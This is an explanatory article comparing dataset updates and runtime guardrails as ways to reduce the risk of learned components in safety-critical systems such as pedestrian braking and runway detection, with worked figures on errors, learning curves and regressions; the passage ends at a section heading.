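# Dataset updates and software guardrails: two ways to reduce the risk of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

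## What makes a learned component hazardous, and where the two remedies act

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as car brakes, flight controls or a radiotherapy machine. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples are the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and the software that reads scans in a hospital. A learned component will sometimes give a wrong output, and engineers have two standard remedies. In a dataset update, they add, remove, relabel or reweight training examples to match the conditions of use, then retrain the model and release it again. A guardrail is software outside the learned component that limits, checks or replaces the component's output while the system runs, without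 changing the model.

Both remedies aim to lower risk, which safety engineering defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a person without braking. No one can reduce risk to zero. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use. For the same aircraft, that level differs between commercial and military service.

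A system can be hazardous without breaking down, as when a pedestrian detector misses someone while every part of it runs exactly as built. ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard in terms of "malfunctioning behaviour" (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). Car engineers therefore have a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough for the situation.

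Safety claims also hold only for stated conditions. The conditions engineers design a system for are its operating domain, called the operational design domain (ODD) in driving. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a tiny ODD for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. This ODD covers only single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a constant direction at under 15 km/h.

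### A specification made of examples

Safety engineering normally starts from a written specification. Engineers state what each component must do, refine that statement step by step, and check each refinement against the previous one, so that an assessor can trace the finished software back to the hazards it must prevent. Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component breaks this process because its specification is replaced by a training set, which is necessarily incomplete.

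The requirement at the top of the chain is still easy to write. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. But nobody has a rule that determines, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues point to evidence that rules capture human categories like this one only in part, and that people need examples as well. If so, learning from examples may be the only way to build a function that recognizes pedestrians. Partial rules do exist, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall.

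Between training examples, the model relies on what the National Academies committee describes as a form of smoothness, the assumption that an input lying between examples should get an answer lying between their labels. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) observe in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that where there are no examples nearby, the output depends entirely on the inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the type of model. They distinguish this problem from risk in the strict sense, where engineers know the distribution of outcomes and can calculate an expected loss. Under epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, engineers know only part of the distribution or none of it. Testing on examples held back from the same collection helps engineers estimate the risk, but they learn little from it about the uncertainty.

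### Where wrong outputs come from

The simplest source of error is a gap in what the training data cover. A detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs will have difficulty with signs in harsh weather. Such gaps are common because of how people gather data. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, told a webinar that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business processes, with no connection to the setting where the technology will be used (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

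Rare cases suffer even when the data include them. Training adjusts the model to make its average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, $L$ is the penalty for the difference between them, and $m$ is the number of examples. A kind of case that makes up one in a thousand examples carries one thousandth of the weight. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show a person pushing a bicycle at night. One version of the model makes 2,000 errors on the ordinary images and 10 on the rare ones. A second version makes 1,900 and 90 respectively. The second has the lower total, 1,990 against 2,010, so training that counts all errors equally favours it, even though it fails on nine in ten of the people with bicycles.

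That trade-off gets worse when cases that were rare in training become common in use. Such a change in the mix of cases is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. The mix changes, for example, when a hospital that treats many military veterans or rural patients installs an imaging model from a university hospital. Other causes are gaps in the training data's coverage and training on simulated scenes, which developers often need for events too rare or dangerous to record. A difference in equipment alone can also cause a shift. According to the National Academies, models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines.

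Sometimes a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. Engineers found that one system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. If the test photographs also show bears in snow, a high test score will not expose this spurious correlation. Labels can also be wrong. For object recognition, a person has to draw a box around every object in every training image and name the object. A missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong name can all harm the trained model.

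Other errors start before the model processes its input. A distant figure in rain, fog, smoke or low light may produce an image that fits several descriptions, and a person behind a parked van does not appear in the image. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and it includes noise in measurements and labels. To find out whether more data would help, the National Academies committee suggests plotting accuracy against the amount of training data and checking whether the curve is still rising.

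On a public road, which the committee calls an open world, a system will also meet objects that were not in its training set, even inside its operating domain. Detecting that an object is new is unreliable because a network learns only the features that its training task required. A new object that differs in some other respect can produce the same internal signals as a familiar one.

### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

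Frueh quotes George Pappas, the University of Pennsylvania engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion. The committee makes a similar comparison with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on which a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent but is fifty million times as high as one in a billion. The committee writes in its report that this gap is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Salay and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about cars in 2017. They argued that where safety demands are high, more or better training data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough, so the rest of the software has to tolerate errors.

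The two figures measure slightly different things, though. An ImageNet error is one wrong label on one photograph, whereas a braking system gets many images of the same person. Borg and colleagues allowed for this in their requirements for SMIRK. They asked for 93 percent accuracy on pedestrians within 80 metres and at most 7 percent misses within 50 metres, which is ordinary machine-learning performance. They also required that, in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the recogniser miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Misses within a run are not independent, because five images from the same half-second show the same person in the same clothes and light. Whatever caused a miss in the first image will probably cause one in the rest. If misses were independent, a 7 percent miss rate would produce five in a row fewer than two times in a million. Repeated images therefore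 narrow the gap, but the error rate per image is not enough to work out by how much.

Dietterich said at the same webinar that machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work in every environment. The National Academies committee found minimal contact between the two communities, and its most important finding was the need to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures.

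### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

SMIRK is simple enough that one error can be traced through the whole system. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and software calculates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds (about 78 metres at 70 km/h), the learned recogniser processes the part of the camera image where the radar found the object. If the recogniser reports a pedestrian, and a further check finds the image similar enough to the training data, the braking module applies full braking.

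Suppose the recogniser fails to report a pedestrian who is there. The radar still detects the object, but the braking module acts only on a recognised pedestrian, so it does not brake. Unless the driver brakes, the car hits the person. Borg and colleagues call this hazard a missed pedestrian and rate its severity very high, but count the driver's ability to step in as a mitigating factor. The opposite error, reporting a pedestrian where there is a traffic cone or an animal, leads to ghost braking, which can also kill and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

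On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running an experimental Uber automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. The label then kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but was never "pedestrian". Each time it changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it sometimes predicted that she would stay where she was and sometimes that she would travel along the next lane.

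At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system placed the woman in the SUV's path. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to nonexistent hazards. Avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the system permitted, and the design ruled out emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the crash, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The SUV could have stopped in time if it had braked 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was still about 74 metres away. With the deceleration that Tempe police calculated for that car and road, a vehicle at 45 mph stops in roughly 22 metres.

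The National Academies committee cites the crash as a perception error with fatal consequences. The NTSB record supports that, but it also documents several other factors between the wrong label and the death, namely the discarded position record, the one-second delay, the ban on braking to soften a crash and the distracted operator. Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, and the NTSB judged that this removed a layer of safety redundancy. The changes Uber made after the crash all act downstream of the label. It changed the software to keep the position record when a label changes and to brake even when that would only soften a crash, and it left Volvo's system on.

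### Where each remedy acts

A wrong output and a harm are separate events. For harms that begin with a wrong output, the probability splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong output}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{wrong output})$$

A dataset update makes the component less likely to err. A guardrail makes an error less likely to cause harm, and it can also make the harm less severe, since a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits at a lower speed. Suppose a recogniser misses the pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, and one miss in 50 ends in a collision because drivers usually brake. That gives one collision in 50,000 encounters, and halving either probability makes it one in 100,000. For a dataset update, this assumes that the remaining misses are no more dangerous than the ones it removed, which may not be true when training favours common cases.

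In principle, a dataset update can fix any error that comes from the data. Engineers can collect images of a condition they had overlooked, add rare cases or give them more weight, correct bad labels, and add photographs of bears on grass to break a spurious correlation. But engineers have to find the fault first, so an update can cover a new object only after they have noticed and recorded it. Updates mostly can't fix errors caused by ambiguous sensing, because more training images won't make a hidden child visible in the picture.

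A guardrail acts on the component's output, so it can catch an error whatever the cause, provided something outside the component reveals the error. This may be ground truth, which is a value that engineers trust independently of the component, such as a measured distance or a surveyed map. It may also be a partial rule, such as the nine-foot limit on pedestrians. A guardrail has a monitor, which tests whether to trust an input or an output, and a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour that takes over after a rejection. For example, a car can slow down when the camera image is ambiguous, or stop before it reaches an obstacle that no training label describes. A guardrail can miss a plausible error. If software reports a clear lung on a scan that contains a tumour, no simple rule contradicts it. Fog that obscures the camera's view may also obscure the view of the guardrail's sensor, which is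 called a common-cause failure.

Guardrails also raise false alarms, meaning they intervene when the learned output was acceptable. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images to prevent ghost braking, so it can cancel a reported pedestrian but cannot add one that was missed. If a real pedestrian looks too different from the people in the training data, the check will cancel a correct detection, and the car will not brake.

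## How training data is corrected to match the operating domain

SMIRK will keep failing on pedestrians who look unlike anyone in its training data until engineers add similar people to the data and retrain it. The National Academies committee calls this repeated correction an "outer loop" and considers it a requirement for any system in an open world. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, engineers have to collect training data and separate verification data for it, retrain the recogniser, and change the path-planning software so that the car behaves properly around it.

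| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the domain | Operating requirements and expert knowledge | Measurable conditions, each with a range |
| Compare the dataset with it | The conditions and the existing data | Conditions with too few examples |
| Notice a failure | Records from tests and from use | A case that the model got wrong |
| Look for the cause | The failed case, its sensor record and the training data | A decision on whether new data can help |
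| Find or make similar examples | A pool of recordings, or a simulator | New examples |
| Label them | The new examples and a labelling rule | Examples with correct answers |
| Retrain | Old and new examples | A candidate model |
| Release | The candidate and its test results | A new version, or a return to an earlier step |

### Describing the domain in numbers

Engineers first describe the operating domain in measurable parameters, because they can't check a dataset against a phrase like "good weather". Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues set out a way to do this for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind, or the brightness and blur of a camera image. Operational parameters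 describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude and its Mach number (its speed divided by the speed of sound). System health parameters specify whether the component must still work after a fault, such as a sensor failure. Each parameter has a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a distribution showing how often the values occur.

In one worked example, a learned component has to handle takeoffs at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The engineers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero feet and above and leave lower takeoffs to other software. They also use the limits to list the examples they need: edge cases, where one parameter reaches its limit, and corner cases, where several do so together. They can exclude impossible corner cases, such as those at 15,000 feet, where no airport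 has a runway.

The description of the operating domain can itself be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, and if nobody thought of them when writing the description, engineers will discover the gap only in service. A missing parameter is harder to find than a wrong limit. If the description covers speed and altitude but not air temperature, the model can receive an ordinary-looking speed and altitude in unusually warm air and give a response that suits different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelty data and warn that a monitor may be unable to detect them in operation. This is because the feature that distinguishes them is not on the list of parameters. Data-handling mistakes can also produce inputs that look ordinary. For example, a scaling error can turn 20,000 feet into 2,000, which is a normal altitude for a takeoff.

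### From a description to data requirements

Once engineers have described the operating domain, they can write requirements for the data. The best-known method for this comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) groups the requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

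Relevance is how closely the data match the intended conditions of use. A car's training images should come from a camera mounted about where the car's camera will be, and a diagnostic tool for UK hospitals should be trained on images from the X-ray machine models those hospitals use. Completeness means that the data cover every dimension in the domain description. For a car that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues would require images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights, and on urban roads lit by street lights.

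Accuracy mostly concerns labels. If a recogniser has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, labellers need to know which part of the body counts as the position. In the AMLAS example, they mark the point nearest the roadway. Balance concerns the mix of cases, and a dataset can be unbalanced even if it has equal numbers in each output class. For example, DeepMind trained a model for predicting acute kidney failure on records in which 93.6 percent of the patients were male, although doctors would use the model for women too.

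It is easy to compare an existing dataset with these requirements one dimension at a time. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a breakdown for an NVIDIA dataset of more than 8,000 hours. About 84 percent of the data comes from daytime, 9 percent from night and 7 percent from twilight. Roads are dry in 70 percent, wet in 25 percent and covered in snow or ice in 5 percent, and 4 percent of the driving is rural. If these conditions occurred independently, snowy or icy roads at night would make up 0.45 percent of the data, or about 37 hours, of which about an hour and a half would be rural. The true figures may be higher because darkness and snow tend to coincide in winter, but engineers have to count the combinations directly to find out.

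Five dimensions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and ten give more than a million. No team can cover every combination, so Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to look systematically for gaps and to justify in writing any they leave. They accept, for example, that nobody can practicably film young children running in front of fast cars.

The right mix also depends on the purpose of the data. Naumann and colleagues matched their data to real driving, which suits a study of average performance. The National Academies committee wants engineers to choose training data so that the model reaches a set accuracy in each scenario, with lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. The training data must then include rare, dangerous cases more often than a car would meet them. Engineers also need data to calibrate the model's confidence, so that outputs with a stated probability of 99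 percent are right 99 percent of the time. This calibration data should match real use as closely as possible, but engineers need comparatively little of it.

### What practitioners say about specifying data

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked ten practitioners how they do this. The interviewees came from academia and from five companies in fields such as driving, telecommunications and industrial cameras. The researchers identified 17 challenges from the answers and sorted them into six groups.

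Six interviewees said they had no requirements for the variety of the data and no test of its completeness. One had a requirement to collect data under varying weather conditions but did not know what it meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and some teams relied on undocumented habits. Three said the operating domain itself was unclear, and five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One of these five explained that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

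Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the researchers relied on company contacts to suggest interviewees. Still, the complaint about quantities is consistent with the published guidance. AMLAS tells engineers to specify a distribution, but its example requirement for lighting lists the conditions and not how many images each one needs. The National Academies committee also put better tools for specifying and collecting data first on its list of research gaps.

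### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

Engineers learn of some failures from a collision or a driver's intervention, but many go unnoticed because nothing bad happens when the model misses something. To catch these, engineers can have a monitor save unusual inputs for later study. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees found monitors as hard to specify as data. Five struggled to define what a monitor should measure or where to set its limits. Four could see only their models' inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. Without a measure of variety, engineers also can't easily tell which saved inputs would add anything to the training set.

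The interviewees had other worries about monitors. Cars have little spare computing power, so a monitor must use little of it, and it can also disturb the timing of other software. One interviewee said that putting each detection through a second check lowered the share of real objects the system reported. Another objected that responsibility for safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when the two should share it. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which would also put requirements on the training data, but they did not test whether this works.

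After a failure, engineers need to decide whether the training data caused it. They can start by checking whether the object is visible in the sensor record. If it isn't, they need a different sensor or more cautious driving. In experiments with *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of fog, adding radar to camera and lidar (a laser scanner) improved detection at every density. If the object is visible, engineers can check the labels of similar training images, or alter the background and see whether the output changes. Attribution methods identify the training examples that most influenced an output. The National Academies committee compares these methods to software debuggers and notes that they are labour-intensive.

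Even when the cause of a failure seems obvious, the best data to add may come from a different condition. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) started with clear-weather images and added real images of one other condition at a time. For night scenes, adding night images gave a better score (24.50) than adding rain images (21.53), as expected. For fog, however, images of rain and snow helped more than images of fog.

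### How much data an improvement needs

Before collecting anything, engineers can estimate how much data they need from a learning curve, which relates a model's error to the size of its training set. The usual form is a power law:

$$\text{error}(n) = a \cdot n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $a$ depends on the problem, and $b$ sets how fast the error falls. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found curves of this form in every area it tested. Most theoretical work had predicted that $b$ would be 0.5 or 1, but the paper concluded that engineers have to measure it for each problem. It also found that a model trained on a very small dataset does little better than guessing, so a pilot study can have too few examples to be useful.

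Suppose that $b$ is 0.3. To halve the error, engineers must multiply the data by a factor $k$ such that $k^{-0.3} = 1/2$:

$$k = 2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$$

With $b$ at 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times the data, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. With $b$ at 0.5, each halving would take only four times the data. Reducing the error from 5 percent to one in a billion with $b$ at 0.3 would take about $5 \times 10^{25}$ times as much data, even if the curve kept its shape all the way. It probably would not, because some images are ambiguous and some labels are noisy.

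The estimate can be far off even when the curve is extended only a short way. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) fitted four types of curve to results from 600,000 ImageNet photographs and used them to predict how many photographs a model would need for 67 percent accuracy. The model needed 900,000. The curves' accuracy predictions at that size were off by only 1 to 6 percent, but their estimates of the number of photographs were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Where a curve is nearly flat, adding photographs barely raises accuracy, so a small error in predicted accuracy produces a large error in the number of photographs. Mahmood and colleagues therefore advise teams to plan for up to five rounds of collection and to refit the curve after each.

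Driving models seem to follow similar curves. Naumann and colleagues trained one model design on amounts of driving that doubled from 16 hours to 8,192. According to the summary of their results in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the data, both against recorded driving and in simulation. Each doubling therefore gave a similar gain, although the first added only 16 hours of driving and the last added 4,096. Rare manoeuvres can depart from these overall trends. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated collisions mostly fell along a power law as data grew, but the results for reversing, which was rare, varied widely. The researchers saw no reversing collisions beyond 5,000 training scenes, but this is weak evidence because there were so few chances for one to occur.

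### Searching for rare cases

Learning curves make random collection hopeless for rare conditions. If a condition appears in 0.1 percent of frames, engineers who want 10,000 examples of it need

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.001} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

random frames. If the error on that condition also follows a curve with $b$ at 0.3, halving it takes about 100 million. Labelling costs make this worse. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that outlining ten cars in each of 100,000 images takes between 170 and 460 days of continuous work. At that rate, ten million images would take between 47 and 126 years. So engineers search for the examples they want before they label anything.

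A simple search uses the information stored with each recording, such as the time and place. Teams can also stage the situation they need, as the robotaxi company Waymo did with school buses in Austin. In active learning, the model itself helps with the selection. Engineers train several versions of it, called an ensemble, run them all on unlabelled images and send the images on which they disagree most to the labellers. One measure of disagreement is

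$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} H(p_e)$$

where $p_e$ is the probability that version $e$ gives for an object at some point in the image, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $|E|$ versions, and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a probability of one half. If two versions both give one half, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The image is probably ambiguous, and a label for it would teach the model little. If one version is certain that there is a person and the other is certain that there is not, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. Here the training data have left the question open, and a label can settle it. The method has a blind spot, though. If every version confidently reports an empty road where a person is standing, the disagreement is zero and the image stays in the pool.

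Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) tested this at NVIDIA in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. They had trained their detector on 850,000 images, few of which showed pedestrians or cyclists at night. They used recording data to gather two million unlabelled night images. An ensemble of eight models picked 19,000 of these, and human experts separately picked 19,000. The team trained the same detector design with each selection added and compared the results with the original detector.

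On test images drawn from both selections, training on the ensemble's images improved bicycle detection by 5.94 percent, against 1.36 percent for the experts' images. For people, the gains were 3.28 and 0.74 percent. But half of those test images were the ensemble's own choices, which favours a model trained on similar images. On test images chosen only by the experts, the gaps were smaller, at 3.18 against 2.28 percent for bicycles and 1.35 against 1.28 percent for people. These results suggest that both selections helped and that the automatic one did at least as well, for about the same labelling cost.

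In another experiment, the team allowed images already in the training set to be selected again, so that difficult ones appeared more than once. After three rounds, the detector had learned from 402,000 different images and reached an average precision of 73.2, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false reports. A detector trained once on all 850,000 images scored 69.0. Nearly all the improvement was in the weaker classes. The score for bicycles rose from 55.6 to 65.3, while the score for cars fell from 92.3 to 91.9.

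### Making examples that nobody has recorded

When recordings are too dangerous or expensive to make, engineers can generate examples. The simplest method is to alter existing ones. Hawkins and colleagues describe a cancer classifier that must tolerate chest X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees. Engineers can add copies of each image to the training data, rotated in one-degree steps. A simulator can produce entirely new scenes with exact labels, because the software sets the position of every object.

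In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), some of them at Airbus, used a commercial flight simulator to help train a runway detector for night conditions. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports to train on and added 10,000 simulated images from 199 airports, half by day and half by night, keeping the detector and the number of training steps the same. They then tested it on real photographs from eight airports that appeared in neither training set.

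| Training data | Score on 200 real day images | Score on 200 real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real day images | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| The same, plus 10,000 simulated images | 66.77 | 43.38 |

The night score nearly tripled with no real night images in training. It was still far below the day score, so simulation closed only part of the gap. The gain cannot all be attributed to the night scenes, because the simulated images also added 180 airports. Chigot and colleagues do not give a night score for a detector trained with simulated day images alone, which would separate the two effects. They report that a detector trained only on simulated images scored 43.22 at night, so the real daytime photographs added almost nothing to the night score.

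In driving research, however, much of the benefit that researchers had credited to synthetic data came from longer training. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier researchers often trained models first on synthetic images and then on real ones, which gave those models twice as much training as the real-data model used for comparison. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training of a detector that used only real data, its score rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Five earlier methods that used synthetic data had scored between 35.4 and 38.1 with the same amount of training.

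Their own method inserts three-dimensional models of objects into real video. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 under normal training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 under doubled training. These scores cover ordinary driving, where real examples are plentiful. Synthetic data may help more where there are no real examples. *FrozenDrive* (2026) generated night and rain scenes from text prompts and added them to normal-weather data. At night, the resulting driving model detected objects better and planned its path with smaller errors than one trained on the normal-weather data alone.

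Teams also have to choose which conditions to simulate. In the *FogDrive* experiments, detectors trained on several fog densities outperformed those trained on one. Training directly on foggy images also worked better than using software to remove the fog first. Standard measures of image quality did not predict detector performance, so an image that looks right to a person may not be useful for training. The fog in *FogDrive* is simulated, so these comparisons still need to be repeated in real fog. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers who use a simulator to identify where it differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

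### Labelling, retraining and release

Real recordings need labels, and automatic labelling makes errors. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images using the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. These labels are wrong when equipment is badly calibrated or a cloud hides the runway. In medicine, experts disagree about the correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30 percent fewer errors after the researchers replaced a majority vote among three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on through discussion. Wrong labels affect test results as well as the model, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label in the test data is wrong.

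Engineers then retrain, usually on the old and new data together. They can also change how much each example counts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the only addition to the average loss given earlier. In the invented example of people pushing bicycles at night, training selected a model with 1,900 ordinary errors and 90 rare ones over a model with 2,000 and 10. If each rare image has weight $w$, the totals become $1{,}900 + 90w$ and $2{,}000 + 10w$, and the second model has the lower total once $w$ exceeds 1.25. At a weight of 10, the totals are 2,800 and 2,100. The second model makes 100 more errors on ordinary images, and engineers have to judge whether those are less dangerous than the 80 errors it avoids on rare images.

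Before release, a separate team should test the model on verification data that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues insist on this because developers who know which images a model fails on can always find a version that passes on those images without fixing the general weakness. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, including combinations of conditions that ordinary data collection would miss, such as fog, rain and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

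The verification data need updating too. Haussmann and colleagues' improved night detectors scored about the same as the old ones on the original test set, because that set did not capture the conditions in which they had improved. Gaps in a test set can also hide regressions, which are cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

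## Checking that a retrained model is safer than the old one

A programmer who edits one function in ordinary software can usually trace which other parts of the program depend on it. Engineers who retrain a network have no such list, because every output depends on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose they train an existing model a little further on one new image $x'$. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error on $x'$. The output for some other image $x$ then changes by roughly

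$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\eta \, s \, \bigl(\nabla_w h(x) \cdot \nabla_w h(x')\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $s$ is the slope of the penalty at the output for $x'$, and $\nabla_w h(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output for $x$. The product in brackets is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights, and it is rarely exactly zero. So training on cyclists at night can improve or worsen the output for a pedestrian at noon.

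Chance adds to this, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 percent.

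### Cases fixed and cases newly broken

The gain in accuracy from an update is the difference between two shares of the test cases:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share fixed} - \text{share newly broken}$$

A gain of one percentage point in accuracy can mean that the update fixed 3 percent of cases and broke 2 percent. On 10,000 test images, that is 300 corrections and 200 regressions. If the corrections are traffic cones that the old model mistook for people, and the regressions are people the new model misses, the new model is more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

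A negative flip is a regression on a single test case. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, and they measured it on ImageNet for several kinds of update. The share of test cases that each update fixed can be calculated from their other figures.

| Change between old and new model | Old error (%) | New error (%) | Fixed (%) | Newly broken (%) |
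|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but a new training run | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.39 | 6.44 |
| Twice as many training photographs | 28.58 | 23.65 | 8.91 | 3.98 |
| A larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 | 9.28 | 4.89 |

Doubling the data removed about a sixth of the errors, but in nearly 4 percent of all cases the new model was wrong where the old one had been right. Such regressions also appear in the first row, where the data did not change, so engineers who find them after a dataset update can't conclude that the new data were bad. The highest rate, 8.05 percent, came from adding 500 new classes of object to a model that had learned 500. Adding a category such as electric scooters may therefore also cause regressions. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent them.

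Simple models can also lose correct answers when retrained. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues trained pairs of basic statistical models on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random seed. On average, the second model kept 94.5 percent of the first one's correct answers. They also found that adding a large, noisy dataset often raised accuracy while the model lost more of its old correct answers.

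Their example is a company that checks expense receipts with text-recognition software and a list of fake names such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. If an update makes the software read the zeros as letters, it returns the genuine company name and the fake receipt is accepted. The list is a guardrail built around the old model's behaviour, and the update improves average accuracy but disables the list. Engineers who retrain a component therefore also need to retest its guardrails.

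The newest measurements come from Sheng and Lu (2026), who compared five pairs of successive open language models on six sets of questions in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They count regressions as a share of the answers that the old model got right, which gives higher figures than a share of all cases. On that measure, when Yan and colleagues doubled the data, the new model got 5.6 percent of the old model's correct answers wrong. For the language models, the figure ranged from 2.6 percent (31 of 1,196 answers to school arithmetic problems) to 55.2 percent (248 of 449 answers to harder mathematics problems). At both extremes, the new version was more accurate overall. The 55.2 percent probably overstates the harm, because the old model had solved few of the harder problems and may have got some of them right by luck.

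Engineers also need enough test cases to tell a real improvement from noise. If a retrained model corrects the old model's output on 3 percent of 1,000 test images and introduces errors on another 2 percent, it makes 30 corrections and 20 regressions. Even if corrections and regressions were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in ten. With 10,000 images, the same percentages give 300 corrections and 200 regressions, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

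### Forgetting, and models that only look alike

A model can also lose a whole skill through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier tasks when engineers train a model on one task after another. If a team trains a daytime detector further on night images alone, the average loss contains no daytime examples, so nothing corrects the weights when the daytime outputs drift. The training loss keeps falling even as daytime accuracy drops.

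Retraining on old and new data together keeps the old examples in the loss, but the new model can still get some of them wrong. Srivastava and colleagues found that retrained models make errors on individual examples that the old model got right, even when the task stays the same. Earlier research they cite found that the examples that most often go from right to wrong during training tend to be difficult, such as atypical inputs and mislabeled images. Atypical inputs may be the most important ones in a safety-critical system.

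Two models can also score similarly in testing but perform differently in use. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test together don't determine which of many possible models engineers get. In an invented example, models A and B both have a 5 percent error rate on a test set in which 2 percent of the images show night scenes. Model A is wrong on 10 percent of the night images and model B on 40 percent, but B makes slightly fewer errors by day. In a northern winter, when 40 percent of the driving takes place at night, model A's error rate rises to 6.9 percent and model B's to 18.6 percent.

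### Training for fewer regressions

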